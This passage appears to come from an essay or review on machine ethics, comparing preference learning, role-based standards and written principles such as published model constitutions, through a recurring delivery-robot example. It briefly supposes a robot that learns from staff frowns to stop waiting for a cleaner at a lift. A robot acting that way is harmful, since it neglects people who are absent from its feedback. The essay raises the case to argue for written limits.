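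In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton (2024) go further and reject preferences as the foundation of alignment. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a ranking of outcomes leaves out much of what matters. A utility function also assumes that a person can compare any two outcomes, but some values may not be comparable. If Ana can't say how many prompt deliveries would make up for losing her privacy, there may be no right number for the robot to learn.

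They propose that AI systems instead meet standards that suit their social role, and that everyone affected negotiate those standards. A courier, for example, is expected to keep out of people's way, not open their parcels and not tell the manager who looked unhappy. These standards fit the delivery robot fairly well, and people can write them without estimating Ana's utility function.

People negotiate on the basis of what they want, so preferences still matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept this, because they deny only that preferences are the foundation. In practice, the cleaner may be left out of the negotiation. The standards will also have gaps, since "keep out of people's way" doesn't specify which side Ana likes the robot to pass on. The robot could learn that from her reactions, but it seems a stretch to call the result ethics. Vishwanath and colleagues similarly complain that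 some examples in the research they reviewed seemed to be more about preferences than ethics, such as a robot chef that learns to cook what its owner likes.

### Written principles

Arnold and colleagues argue that a machine needs explicit legal, ethical and moral principles, partly so that it can account for what it does. They imagine someone asking a robot in a queue what it is doing. The robot could say that it is doing what it has learned counts as standing in line, that it wants a ticket, or that this is how queues work. A system that had only imitated people in queues would have trouble giving the last two answers. If Ana asks the delivery robot why it went round her, it might truthfully answer "your frowns lower my score", but she wouldn't recognise that reason as consideration.

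Companies now use written principles. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and asks the model to use judgement. It also lists a few hard constraints that the model must never break, however good the argument for breaking them seems. These constraints limit what the model may do and are not weighed against other considerations, so they resemble the needs that Rolf, Crook and Steil wanted. Written principles can also protect people who will never react, because a designer can write "do not deceive users" or "count people who are not present" without relying on anyone's facial expressions.

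But writing the principles down brings back the second premise of the argument, that nobody can write everything down. Tuttösí and colleagues' home robot already needs many rules. After someone fetches a knife, the robot checks further requests more strictly for 30 minutes, and after someone fetches a medicine with overdose potential, it does so for four hours. Other rules cover age, allergies, privacy and which room the user is in. The rules are easy to inspect, which is an advantage over a trained network. But Tuttösí and colleagues admit that they don't solve cases that are morally bad but neither dangerous nor illegal, and barging past a cleaner would usually be one of those.

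Sermanet and colleagues had a program write the principles and then amend them to handle difficult cases. With the best of these constitutions, models' answers matched people's judgements on about 84% of the benchmark, a higher rate than with human-written rules or no rules. The program derived its rules from data about what people find undesirable, so the distinction between writing principles and learning them is less clear here.

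The two approaches can be combined by using principles to set limits and people's reactions to adjust what the robot does within them. The delivery robot would start with a written rule against any route on which it expects to hit someone. Ana's frowns could make it keep farther away than the rule requires, but calm faces could never bring it closer than the rule allows. This would protect the stoic colleague and the person with her back turned. At the lift, the staff's frowns would still teach the robot to avoid waiting for the cleaner, so it would also need a written rule to hold the door for everyone.
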